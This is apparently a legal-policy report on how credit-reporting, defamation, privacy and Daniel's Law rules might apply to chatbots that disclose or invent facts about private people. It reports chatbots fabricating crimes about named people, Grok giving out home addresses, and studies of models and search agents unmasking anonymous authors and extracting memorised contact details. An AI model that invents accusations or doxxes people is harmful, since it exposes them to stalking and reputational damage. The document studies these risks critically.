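Suppose another company builds a screening product on the model. The company searches court records, has the model summarise them and score each applicant from 1 to 10, and sells the results to landlords. It would almost certainly be a consumer reporting agency. It would have to take reasonable care to confirm that the eviction was real and investigate if Pruitt disputed it, and it couldn't blame the model for the mistake.

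The developer might still not count as a consumer reporting agency. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), another appeals court held that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, was not one, even though it licensed software to lenders for assessing borrowers, because the lenders, not Fannie Mae, used the software to assemble and evaluate information. A developer that sells API access to a screening company is in a similar position as long as the model works only on records the screening company supplies. Its position is weaker if the model adds facts about Pruitt from its weights or from the developer's own search tool.

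### How far does a disclaimer protect the seller?

A developer can also forbid landlords to use its chatbot this way. OpenAI, for instance, has used its terms to bar users from relying on output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, jobs and housing. People-search sites cited similar terms in their defence years earlier, and the FTC has repeatedly rejected that defence when the seller's conduct contradicted its terms.

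Spokeo, a people-search site, had marketed its profiles to recruiters and background-screening companies. In 2010 it changed its terms to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its profiles for FCRA purposes. The FTC alleged that Spokeo did nothing to make existing customers stop, and the company agreed in 2012 to pay $800,000. In 2013 the FTC settled with Filiquarian, which sold phone apps for searching criminal records. Filiquarian warned in a disclaimer that the apps did not comply with the FCRA, but suggested in its advertisements that customers use them to check job applicants. The FTC warned in the title of its blog post about the case that "just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough".

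Instant Checkmate paid $525,000 in 2014 over similar allegations. In 2023, it and its sister site TruthFinder agreed to pay $5.8 million over claims that they had acted as consumer reporting agencies without following the act. The FTC also alleged that the sites misled people about what their "Remove" and "Flag as Inaccurate" buttons did. These cases all ended in settlements, so they show how the FTC reads the law, but courts could read it differently.

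A disclaimer can work when the seller also takes steps to prevent the prohibited use, as in *Kidd*. Thomson Reuters sold a public-records search platform called CLEAR, and a Georgia state agency used it to check a job applicant even though the contract forbade this. CLEAR's report wrongly showed a criminal conviction, and the applicant lost the job. The court still sided with Thomson Reuters, which had made customers promise not to use CLEAR for FCRA purposes, asked them to state a purpose for their searches and monitored how they used it.

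A frontier developer is probably safe if it follows the same approach. It would have to avoid advertising its model for tenant screening and act when it learns that customers are breaking the rule. A chatbot can also decline to answer someone who mentions that Pruitt is a rental applicant, which a people-search page cannot do. If a developer saw in its logs that thousands of landlords were asking such questions and did nothing, its terms of use might protect it no better than Spokeo's did.

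### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A harder case is the lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software helps employers choose between job applicants. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in California in January 2026 on behalf of everyone in their position. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed by their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before a person has looked at their applications.

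The complaint also alleges that Eightfold adds information from social media profiles, location data, online tracking and other sources. It quotes the company's marketing, which advertised a language model with more than 1.5 billion data points and the profiles of more than a billion people. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the applicants allege that the software labelled people "team player" or "introvert". The FCRA's definition mentions personal characteristics, so a label like this could fall under it, just as a record of unpaid debts could. The applicants argue that Eightfold should have made employers certify that they were following the act, and should have let applicants see and dispute their reports.

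Eightfold disputes these claims (Fortune, 2026). According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it told the media that it does not "scrape social media and the like". In its motion to dismiss, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argued that it makes software that employers use for their own purposes to analyse information applicants give them. In its July brief, it added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) quotes the company describing the FCRA as "a lasting solution — just to a different problem".

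The outcome may depend on where the data came from. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that courts could treat the software as an employer's internal tool if most of its inputs came from the employer. *Zabriskie* would help Eightfold here, since it binds the federal court that has the case. But if Eightfold combined applications with its own data on a billion people, it did more than supply employers with a tool. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raises another possible defence, the exclusion for reports about a company's own dealings with the person. That exclusion covers reports that contain "solely" such information, so outside data would defeat this defence too.

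The applicants also rely on 2024 guidance in which the CFPB said a company could be "assembling" information merely by collecting people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. This reading is the most relevant to AI developers because it treats training itself as a regulated activity. But the guidance covered only algorithms that produce assessments for employers, and FindLaw notes that the bureau rescinded it in May 2025.

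TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide whether the FCRA applies to such software. In 1970 Congress was worried about computers, though it didn't have language models in mind, and it wrote a definition that covers "any written, oral, or other communication" without mentioning how a company produces it. A court that applied the definition to a hiring score would be interpreting the statute in the ordinary way.

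The case moved to federal court in the spring. On October 1, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the FCRA question as undecided. If the applicants win, companies that build hiring or tenant-screening products on frontier models will have reason to worry. The developers of those models would be less affected, because a general chatbot isn't designed for hiring as Eightfold's scores were.

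### The rule that the CFPB withdrew

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have made coverage under the Fair Credit Reporting Act depend less on purpose. A company that sold information on people's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would generally have counted as a consumer reporting agency, whatever its customers wanted the information for. Credit headers would also have come under the act. If a buyer used information to decide on a loan or a lease, it could have counted as a consumer report even if the seller had not expected that use.

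The last change would have made it harder for a chatbot developer to rely on its terms of use once the landlord used the answer about Pruitt's eviction. The developer could still have argued that it was not in the business of assembling or evaluating information on people.

EPIC supported the proposal, arguing that data brokers make their living by assembling information on people. But banks and other companies use credit headers to verify identities and catch fraud, and the rule would have limited that use to the act's permissible purposes. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, the same month it rescinded its hiring guidance. The FCRA's definitions are as broad as before, but the agency is no longer trying to apply them to data brokers as a group.

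### How accurate are credit files?

The FCRA has required reasonable care over accuracy for more than half a century, and errors are still common. In 2003, Congress ordered the FTC to measure them. In the main study, published in 2013, researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports from the three large bureaus and dispute apparent errors. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 21% got a bureau to change their report. The change affected the credit scores of 13%, and about 5% saw their score rise enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

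The dispute process worked for roughly four in five people who used it, though they had expert help. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute, and 84 still believed some of the information was wrong. In 2024, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked over 4,000 volunteers to check their credit reports, and 44% found at least one mistake. That figure is less reliable, because people who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer and nobody verified what they found.

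Complaints have also risen sharply. The CFPB received about 2.7 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2024, about 85% of all its complaints. Some people complain several times and credit-repair companies send complaints in bulk, so the total doesn't measure how many files are wrong. Credit reporting disputes helped push consumer-protection suits in federal courts to a ten-year high in 2025, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

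Many of these cases concern how the agencies investigated disputes rather than the original errors. In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for mishandling disputes and sued Experian for what it called sham investigations. A judge dismissed the FCRA claims against Experian because they were filed too late, but that October allowed an amended version to proceed (Orrick, *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed*, 2025). Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman's claim that her report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited the fees back to her. She argues that three agencies failed to investigate properly, and a judge refused to dismiss the case.

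The bureaus have little incentive to investigate complaints carefully, because they are paid mostly by lenders rather than by the people who complain. A chatbot developer would have similarly weak incentives, because Pruitt may not be a customer and the landlord might never learn that the answer was wrong.

Private lawsuits can make carelessness expensive. In 2022 a coding error at Equifax produced wrong credit scores for three weeks, and the company sent them to lenders. In 2023 a judge dismissed the plaintiffs' negligence claim because Equifax owed them no duty of care under the general law, but let their FCRA claim continue, according to Maatman, Riley and McCormack's *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*. Without the FCRA, the plaintiffs might have got nothing. Instead, Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M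 Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. That is about 160 times the total of the fixed fines in California's broker cases.

### Invented facts about real people

People have mostly had to use other laws when a chatbot has made false claims about them. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit by a gun-rights group and asked for a summary. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open the link, which was true, but then produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the story was false and never published it.

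Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. The Georgia judge ruled that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or the "actual malice" that public figures must prove, and that he had suffered no harm because the only person who read the statement did not believe it.

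Another plaintiff might do better. The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. Riehl was also an unusually careful reader, while Pruitt's landlord believed the answer and acted on it. And Pruitt is a private person, for whom defamation law generally requires less proof of fault. But she would first have to find out what the chatbot had told the landlord, and then show that the developer was at fault.

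If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applied to ChatGPT, warning users about possible mistakes would not remove the duty of accuracy, just as a credit bureau can't avoid that duty by printing "this report may contain mistakes" on its reports. A person could also have an entry investigated without proving defamation.

Europe's GDPR has an accuracy rule that applies regardless of what the information is for. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb cited this rule in a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking everything else about him.

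In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, so a neighbour might well have believed it. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI let it search the web, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model. Whether the GDPR applies to the model's weights is a separate question.

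### What would it mean to dispute an answer?

An FCRA-style accuracy duty for chatbots could require a developer to measure how often its chatbot makes false claims about private people, and to stop the chatbot from accusing a named person of a crime unless it has found and linked to a source. The duty would not require every sentence to be right, and it would not address true information that people would rather keep private, such as Pruitt's phone number.

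The dispute process in credit reporting law would be harder to apply to models, because a credit bureau can look up an entry but a developer has to reproduce an answer. The same question can get different answers on different days, so the developer would need to ask it many times, with web search on and off. Suppose a disputed eviction appears in 2% of answers. An investigator who asked 20 times would miss it about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and would need to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Computers can do this easily, but rewording the question might change the rate.

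If the eviction claim came from a web page, the developer could stop the chatbot from using that page. If it came from the model's weights, the developer could block the claim with a filter or give the model a correction along with any question about Pruitt. The developer would then have to repeat the test, including on each new model. The FCRA has a similar safeguard, which requires a bureau to notify the person if it restores a deleted entry.

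The developer would also have to decide who is right. A bureau asks the bank that reported the debt, but a claim invented by a chatbot often has no source to check with. The FCRA's rule that an agency must delete what it cannot verify would work well for Pruitt's eviction, because little is lost if a chatbot stops making an unsupported claim about a tenant. It would work badly for claims about politicians, who could dispute true but embarrassing stories and hope that the developer found it easier to block the stories than to investigate. A right to dispute chatbot claims would therefore need an exception for matters of public concern, which credit reports rarely cover.

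People also need to know there is something to dispute. If the landlord had used a credit report, he would have had to tell Pruitt and name the agency. A dispute right would help her with a chatbot's answer only if the landlord had the same duty there.

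## What do models reveal about people, and could people-search rules limit it?

True information can also hurt people. A chatbot that gives a stalker someone's correct home address probably breaks no credit reporting law. Chatbots disclose personal information by retrieving it from the web, recalling it from their weights, or inferring it from scattered clues. The best-documented leaks of home addresses come from retrieval. Recall of a private person's phone number seems much rarer, although the tests used small or old models. Inference is improving quickly, and the strongest models can now often name the author of an anonymous text. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, which companies know mainly from lawsuits against people-search sites and other data brokers, could stop a chatbot from giving out some people's addresses, but it would do almost nothing about inference.

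### Addresses from the web

In December 2025 the news site Futurism tested the free web version of xAI's chatbot Grok on 33 people who were not public figures. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that prompts could be as short as a name and the word "address". Grok gave correct, current home addresses for ten people, outdated home addresses for seven and accurate work addresses for another four. In a dozen cases it gave details of the wrong people, often in a list of similar names. It flatly refused only once, and it often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses.

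With only 33 names, the true rate for current home addresses could be anywhere from about one in six to one in two. Even the lower rate would be alarming for a free product. The addresses came at least partly from retrieval, as Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that Futurism's screenshots show Grok citing a data broker for some of them. Anyone could have found the same pages with a search engine, but people-search sites are cluttered and often out of date, and Grok compared them with social media profiles and workplace websites in seconds.

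Retrieval can also turn up documents that few people would think to look for, such as Dolores Pruitt's porch permit. In May 2026, a Gizmodo reporter asked five chatbots for his own phone number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT gave a number he had used for many years before moving abroad, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had sent to the FTC in 2016. ChatGPT also gave his old home address, which was in the same document.

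Novak was following up on Eileen Guo's article about research at the University of Washington. The university's Security and Privacy Research Lab described that work as ongoing in a May notice that includes no success rates. Guo's article also covered people who were getting calls meant for someone else. Novak writes that one of them, a software developer in Israel, started receiving customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

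Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a similar case, which came to light in November. A Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two chatbots had given his number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. The customers wanted a business's number, so the usual safeguard of refusing to reveal a private person's number doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The misdirected contacts alone don't show where the chatbots got the number.

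### Recall from the weights

Researchers usually measure memorisation using an open model with public training data. They find a personal detail in that data, give the model the words that came just before it, and check whether the model reproduces the detail exactly.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether models could complete 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) when given up to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) of the preceding text. Pythia-6.9b, a model with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of the items. It got nearly 20% of the email addresses right but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model tested, with 160 million weights, still completed 2.7%.

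These figures may overstate memorisation, because the preceding text can contain clues to the answer. If a page mentions Dolores Pruitt and the county's web domain, a model can guess her work email address without having seen it. To separate guessing from recall, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found the longest unbroken run of characters that each item shared with the prompt and divided its length by the length of the item. If a page lists a ten-digit fax number ending in 0143 just before a phone number that is identical except that it ends in 0142, the first nine digits of the phone number are already in the prompt, so the overlap is 0.9.

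The researchers tested three multilingual models, with between 560 million and 13 billion weights, in 32 languages. The largest completed 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. When it succeeded, the prompt already contained an average of 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number, compared with 50% and 18% when it failed. Once the researchers excluded cases where the prompt contained much of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. When given a person's name and asked for the contact details, the models produced the right email address at most 0.06% of the time and almost never the right phone number.

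That is strong evidence that earlier tests counted guesses as memories, but weaker evidence about the chatbots people use now, which are far larger and were trained on much more text. There is also at least one clear case of recall without any hint. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model, 5,000 times with only an empty email header. On average over three runs, the model produced 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data. They came from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence. An empty header contains no part of anyone's address, so the model must have memorised them. But an email archive repeats the same addresses many times, in the same format as the prompt, whereas Pruitt's number might appear on only one or two pages.

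### The dispute over memorisation

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank, argues that the law should not treat models as stores of personal data. ICLE's *LLMs Are Not Databases* claims that memorisation is rare, that it mostly affects text that appears many times, and that the people most at risk have a large online presence. It also argues that the law should regulate outputs, because weights that could produce a phone number harm nobody until somebody receives the number.

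ICLE cites tests in which recent large models reproduced about 1% to 4% of ordinary training passages when given the beginning. It also cites an attack on GPT-2 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who generated 600,000 texts and confirmed 604 cases of memorisation, or 0.1%. That percentage is misleading because Carlini's team checked only 1,800 of the most suspicious texts. About a third of those were memorised, and the other 598,200 could have contained more.

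Even a low percentage can represent many people. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models, contains about 278,000 phone numbers without a country code. If Pythia-6.9b could complete 3.3% of them, as it did in the test, that would be about 9,000 numbers. Luo's results suggest that many of these would be guesses from nearby digits, and an attacker would usually need the original text as a prompt.

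Two of ICLE's supporting arguments are doubtful. ICLE says phone numbers are predictable text that models reproduce easily, but Subramani and colleagues found that they were much harder for models to reproduce than email addresses, and that larger models were not consistently better at it. This finding supports ICLE's conclusion, at least for phone numbers. ICLE also argues that repetition is the most reliable predictor of memorisation. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model further on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, then tried to extract patients' and doctors' names. A name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers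 made it learn much faster than normal. A hospital shouldn't assume that a name is safe because it appears once, though results from further training on medical records may be weak evidence about training on the web.

ICLE is probably right that chatbots seldom recall a private person's phone number, but the evidence comes mostly from models that few people use. A developer could settle the question for its own chatbot by choosing several thousand private people whose numbers are in its training data and a similar group whose numbers are not. With web search off, it would ask for each number many times, in several wordings, without including any of its digits in the prompt. The chatbot would have memorised some numbers if it did better on the first group, and would be guessing if it did equally well on both. The developer should count how many people's numbers the chatbot gets right, rather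 than how many answers are correct, and report separately on people whose numbers appear only once in the training data.

Even a test that found no leaks might not be fully reassuring. If the chatbot revealed none of 10,000 people's numbers, the true leak rate would probably be below 0.03% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of people tested). If the training data contained 200 million people's numbers, that could still mean up to 60,000 leaks. Outsiders can't run this test on frontier models because they don't have the training data.

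No experiment can settle ICLE's claim that harm arises at output. The claim is convincing for Pruitt, who worries about strangers calling her, because a phone number that no user can get out of a chatbot does her no harm. It is less convincing when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because the model can then run on other people's computers, where the developer can't block its outputs. If harm does arise at output, that is an argument for strict rules about outputs.

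### Naming people from clues

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), she reports that Claude identified her, even from text she had written in high school. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) adds that 150-word snippets were enough, and that Claude also identified the Semafor writer Tom Chivers from a passage in his 2019 book. Claude may have recognised the published book, but it can't have memorised Piper's unpublished drafts. It failed to identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

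On December 1, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their best material was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names. One of the researchers had helped run the conference, and he did all the tests on the reviews himself so that his colleagues never saw them.

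Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Gemini 4 Argon and 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the researchers gave Fable the conference's public list of reviewers, its score on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose to 76%. The models seem to have learned what many researchers work on and how they write, and to match new text to those patterns. Standard memorisation tests would miss this ability because the models are not reproducing training text.

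Fable identified the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for those with no earlier activity there. Pruitt, with a handful of old forum posts, is probably safe from this kind of recognition. Prolific anonymous posters are at risk, and deleting their posts now would not remove what existing models have already learned. Fable's reported confidence is also a good guide to whether it is right. When it reported at least 25% confidence on the recent public texts, it was correct 87% of the time, so somebody trying to unmask people could ignore its less confident guesses.

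Web search lets a model expose people it learned little about in training. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the tech forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had the agent search for the people behind the accounts. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than people trying to hide. Even if the success rate is lower elsewhere, the low cost matters because online anonymity has depended on investigators not having hours to spend on every account.

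In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much models' ability to identify people depends on search. They based 822 synthetic interviews on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked models to identify the interviewees. Three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) identified 15% to 28% without search, while the best models identified about 48% with it. For two of the open-weight models, they estimate that blocking everything retrievable would still leave about half of the successful identifications.

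### Which chatbots refuse?

Most large chatbots decline direct requests for a private person's address, but they are less consistent when the request is indirect, and they rarely refuse to name an author.

| Test | Request | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison Dupré (Dec 2025) | Addresses of named private people | Grok nearly always answered; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests |
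| Sherman (Jan 2026) | "Someone's" home address | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined |
| Novak (May 2026) | The reporter's own phone number | ChatGPT gave an old one; Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini declined |
| Wen and Li (Oct 2026) | Identify an interviewee, despite an instruction to protect privacy | Correct in 0% to 58% of interviews, depending on the model and settings |
| Desai and colleagues (Dec 2026) | Name the author of a text | No model refused more than 2% of the time |

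Sherman's test was easy to pass, because he didn't name anybody and the chatbots had no address to give. He then asked where else he could find someone's home address. Gemini recommended Whitepages, TruePeopleSearch, Spokeo and AnyWho. ChatGPT at first mentioned people-search services only in general terms, but named ten when asked. Any search engine would give the same help, so this is a smaller failing than giving out an address, but it means the refusal had little effect.

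Grok's refusal in May could mean that xAI had tightened its rules since December, or that Grok had recognised Novak as the person asking. Gemini refused to give Novak's number but, when he typed in a number that he shares freely, correctly told him whose it was. A stalker who had only that number could therefore have used Gemini to find out whose it was.

When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. Two models stopped naming anyone correctly, but Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search results. The developer's logs could then contain an identification that the user never saw.

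The same model can also behave differently across products. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the API. The address tests all predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they don't measure how reliably those models protect an address.

### Daniel's Law

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020 and named it after Daniel Anderl, Judge Esther Salas's murdered son. It protects current and former judges, prosecutors, law-enforcement officers and child-protection investigators, along with close relatives who live with them.

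Under Daniel's Law, a company that receives written notice from a covered person has ten business days to stop disclosing her home address and unpublished home phone number. The statute defines "disclose" very broadly, to include selling, giving, posting or transferring the information, and making it available in a searchable list or database, even if nobody searches for it. Unlike California's deletion rules, Daniel's Law has no general exemption for information that comes from public records, which makes it much more useful against people-search sites.

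A company that misses the deadline must pay the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, plus her legal costs. It may also owe punitive damages if it acted wilfully or recklessly. Since 2023, covered people have been able to assign their claims to someone else, who can sue in their place. Few police officers would hire a lawyer to pursue $1,000 from each of a hundred websites, but a company that collects thousands of claims can afford to.

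Atlas Data Privacy Corporation helped covered people send notices, took over the claims of more than 19,000 of them, and in early 2024 began suing about 150 companies, including data brokers, people-search sites and property-listing services. A company that had ignored 19,000 notices would owe at least $19 million, about 30 times the total of the fixed fines in California's broker cases. Critics see Atlas as a business built on mass litigation. Some defendants also complained that tens of thousands of notices had arrived within a few days, which makes a ten-day deadline hard to meet. But because people can assign their claims, the law can be enforced without relying on a regulator's budget.

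### The free-speech challenge

The companies argue that Daniel's Law punishes them for publishing true information, which the First Amendment usually protects. Their main precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for marketing unless the doctor agreed. Researchers and others could still get the same records. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three, holding that creating and sharing information is speech and that Vermont had singled out one kind of message and one group of speakers. The court also suggested that a privacy law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances would be easier to defend.

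Daniel's Law fits that description better than Vermont's law did, because it applies to journalists and marketers alike once a covered person gives notice. But it restricts speech based on its content. Under an older line of cases, a state can punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance only to protect an interest of the highest order. Protecting judges from murder surely qualifies. The harder questions are whether an ordinary home address is a matter of public significance and whether the law restricts more speech than it needs to.

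In November 2024 Harvey Bartle, a federal judge hearing many of the Atlas cases, refused to strike the law down. He treated it as a privacy law and interpreted it to require at least negligence, so a company would not be liable for a disclosure it took reasonable care to prevent. The companies appealed. In 2025 the federal appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what state of mind the law requires, since a law that punishes careful companies for honest mistakes is harder to defend.

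New Jersey's Supreme Court had by then ruled on a different challenge, brought by Charles Kratovil, a local journalist. He had discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived in Cape May, about two hours away, and wanted to publish the street address. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (June 2025), the court unanimously upheld the law as it applied to him. He could report that the director lived in Cape May, the newsworthy part, but could not print the street and house number. The ruling does not decide whether the law is valid in every other case. A federal court in West Virginia struck down that state's version of the law the same year, in a case against Whitepages.

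Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. If other courts agreed, developers would have a weaker free-speech defence than people-search sites. But a court could still protect a chatbot's answers because users have an interest in receiving information.

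### Applying the law to a chatbot

Pruitt can't use Daniel's Law, because she lives in California and doesn't work in a covered occupation. But suppose her sister is a judge in Newark and sends a frontier developer a written notice with her own address. Three weeks later, somebody asks the developer's chatbot where the judge lives.

If the chatbot searches the web, opens a people-search page and copies the address into its answer, the developer has very probably disclosed it. The statute applies to any person or business, whether or not it is a data broker. The developer might invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for information that others provide. That defence is stronger if the chatbot displays a link or a quotation than if it writes its own answer from several pages. The developer could comply by blocking the address in answers, without waiting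 for the people-search site to remove its page.

If the chatbot recalls the address from its weights, the answer is still a disclosure, and Section 230 would probably help the developer less because no other website supplied the answer. Daniel's Law forbids disclosing the address but not possessing it, so the developer would not have to find it in the weights or remove it, which is a big advantage over a deletion law. Blocking the address in every answer would satisfy the main duty, wherever it came from.

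The sister's lawyers might go further and argue that a model that can output her address makes it "available" in a searchable database, even if nobody asks for it. The developer could respond with ICLE's argument that a model is not a database, but if a court rejected that argument, the developer could be liable for the model itself. Blocking answers that contain the address should still be a good defence, since an address that no user can obtain is hardly available. A developer that had released the weights for download could not use that defence, because anyone running the model could remove the block.

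Negligence would matter more for recall than for retrieval. A developer may not know that its model can produce the address until the notice provides it in writing, and the developer can then test for it. A developer that ignored the notice would be careless, but one that tested thoroughly and missed one oddly worded prompt might not be. The statute is also unclear on whether giving the same address to 500 chatbot users counts as one violation or 500, which could change the damages from $1,000 to $500,000.

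To keep blocking the address, the developer would need a suppression list of judges' and police officers' home addresses. The people the law is meant to stop would have reason to steal that list. Storing scrambled codes instead of addresses, as DROP does, would reduce the risk but make it harder to catch an address written in an unusual way.

Other disclosures would remain legal. The chatbot could tell a user which people-search sites to try. It could identify the sister as the author of an anonymous forum post from her writing style, because a name is not an address or a phone number. If it gave the address of a stranger with the same name, as Grok often did, the stranger would have no claim under Daniel's Law unless he was also covered and had sent a notice.

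Extending the law to everyone would protect Pruitt, but it would weaken the state's best argument in court, which rests on the violence that judges and police officers face because of their work. Stalking victims could make a similar argument. For everyone else, a state would have to show that the danger from an easily found address justifies a limit on true speech. How easily Grok supplied ordinary people's addresses would be useful evidence. *Kratovil* also suggests how a chatbot could handle a newsworthy case, by naming the town where an official lives but not the street.

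## Do trained weights count as personal information in law?

Under Daniel's Law, a developer could leave a judge's address in its model's weights as long as its chatbot never gave it out. A right to deletion may require more, depending on whether weights can count as personal information. If they can, a deletion request covers the model itself and not only the training set and chat logs. California law and the EU's privacy regulators accept that AI can hold personal information, though Hamburg's regulator has argued that a language model never does. None of the privacy orders described here made a frontier developer delete or change a model's weights.

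### What depends on the answer

Suppose a neighbour complains to a chatbot about Dolores Pruitt's porch and mentions that Pruitt has cancer. The developer trains its next model on the chat. Pruitt finds out and asks the developer to delete the information under the law California passed in September 2026, which will cover data no matter who first collected it. The developer can find and delete the chat in its logs and training set. If weights don't count as personal information, it then has nothing more to delete under the law, even if the model can still repeat the diagnosis.

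The answer also affects sales of models. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that if a model contains personal information, licensing the model carries the same obligations as licensing a large database of that information. A developer that sold copies of its weights might then be a data broker in California. The analysis adds that blocking the chatbot's answers might not satisfy a deletion request, partly because the developer has to keep the information to recognise and block it.

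### California's AB 1008

California's legislature addressed the question in 2024 with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1008. The bill lists formats in which personal information can exist, such as paper documents, vinyl records and encrypted files. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an early version also listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks". Industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, and that companies might be unable to handle deletion requests for them.

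Bauer-Kahan replied that text-generating models are a form of compression, like .zip files. She argued that a business could compress personal information into a model and sell the model, and that the law should treat this like selling a compressed spreadsheet. She relied on *Language Modeling Is Compression*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper showed that a language model can help shrink a file, even a picture or sound recording. But it supports her argument less than its title suggests, because restoring the file also takes a separate code made from that file. Unlike a .zip file, which restores everything put into it, a frontier model can reproduce only some of its training text.

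She nevertheless agreed to replace the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". CalPrivacy's staff supported the new wording. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) told the agency's board that the wording only restated existing law, which already lets people see, correct and delete personal information held in AI systems. An industry coalition asked the governor to veto the bill, objecting that it did not define "AI systems" (CCIA (2024)). The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup* gives its effective date as January 1, 2025.

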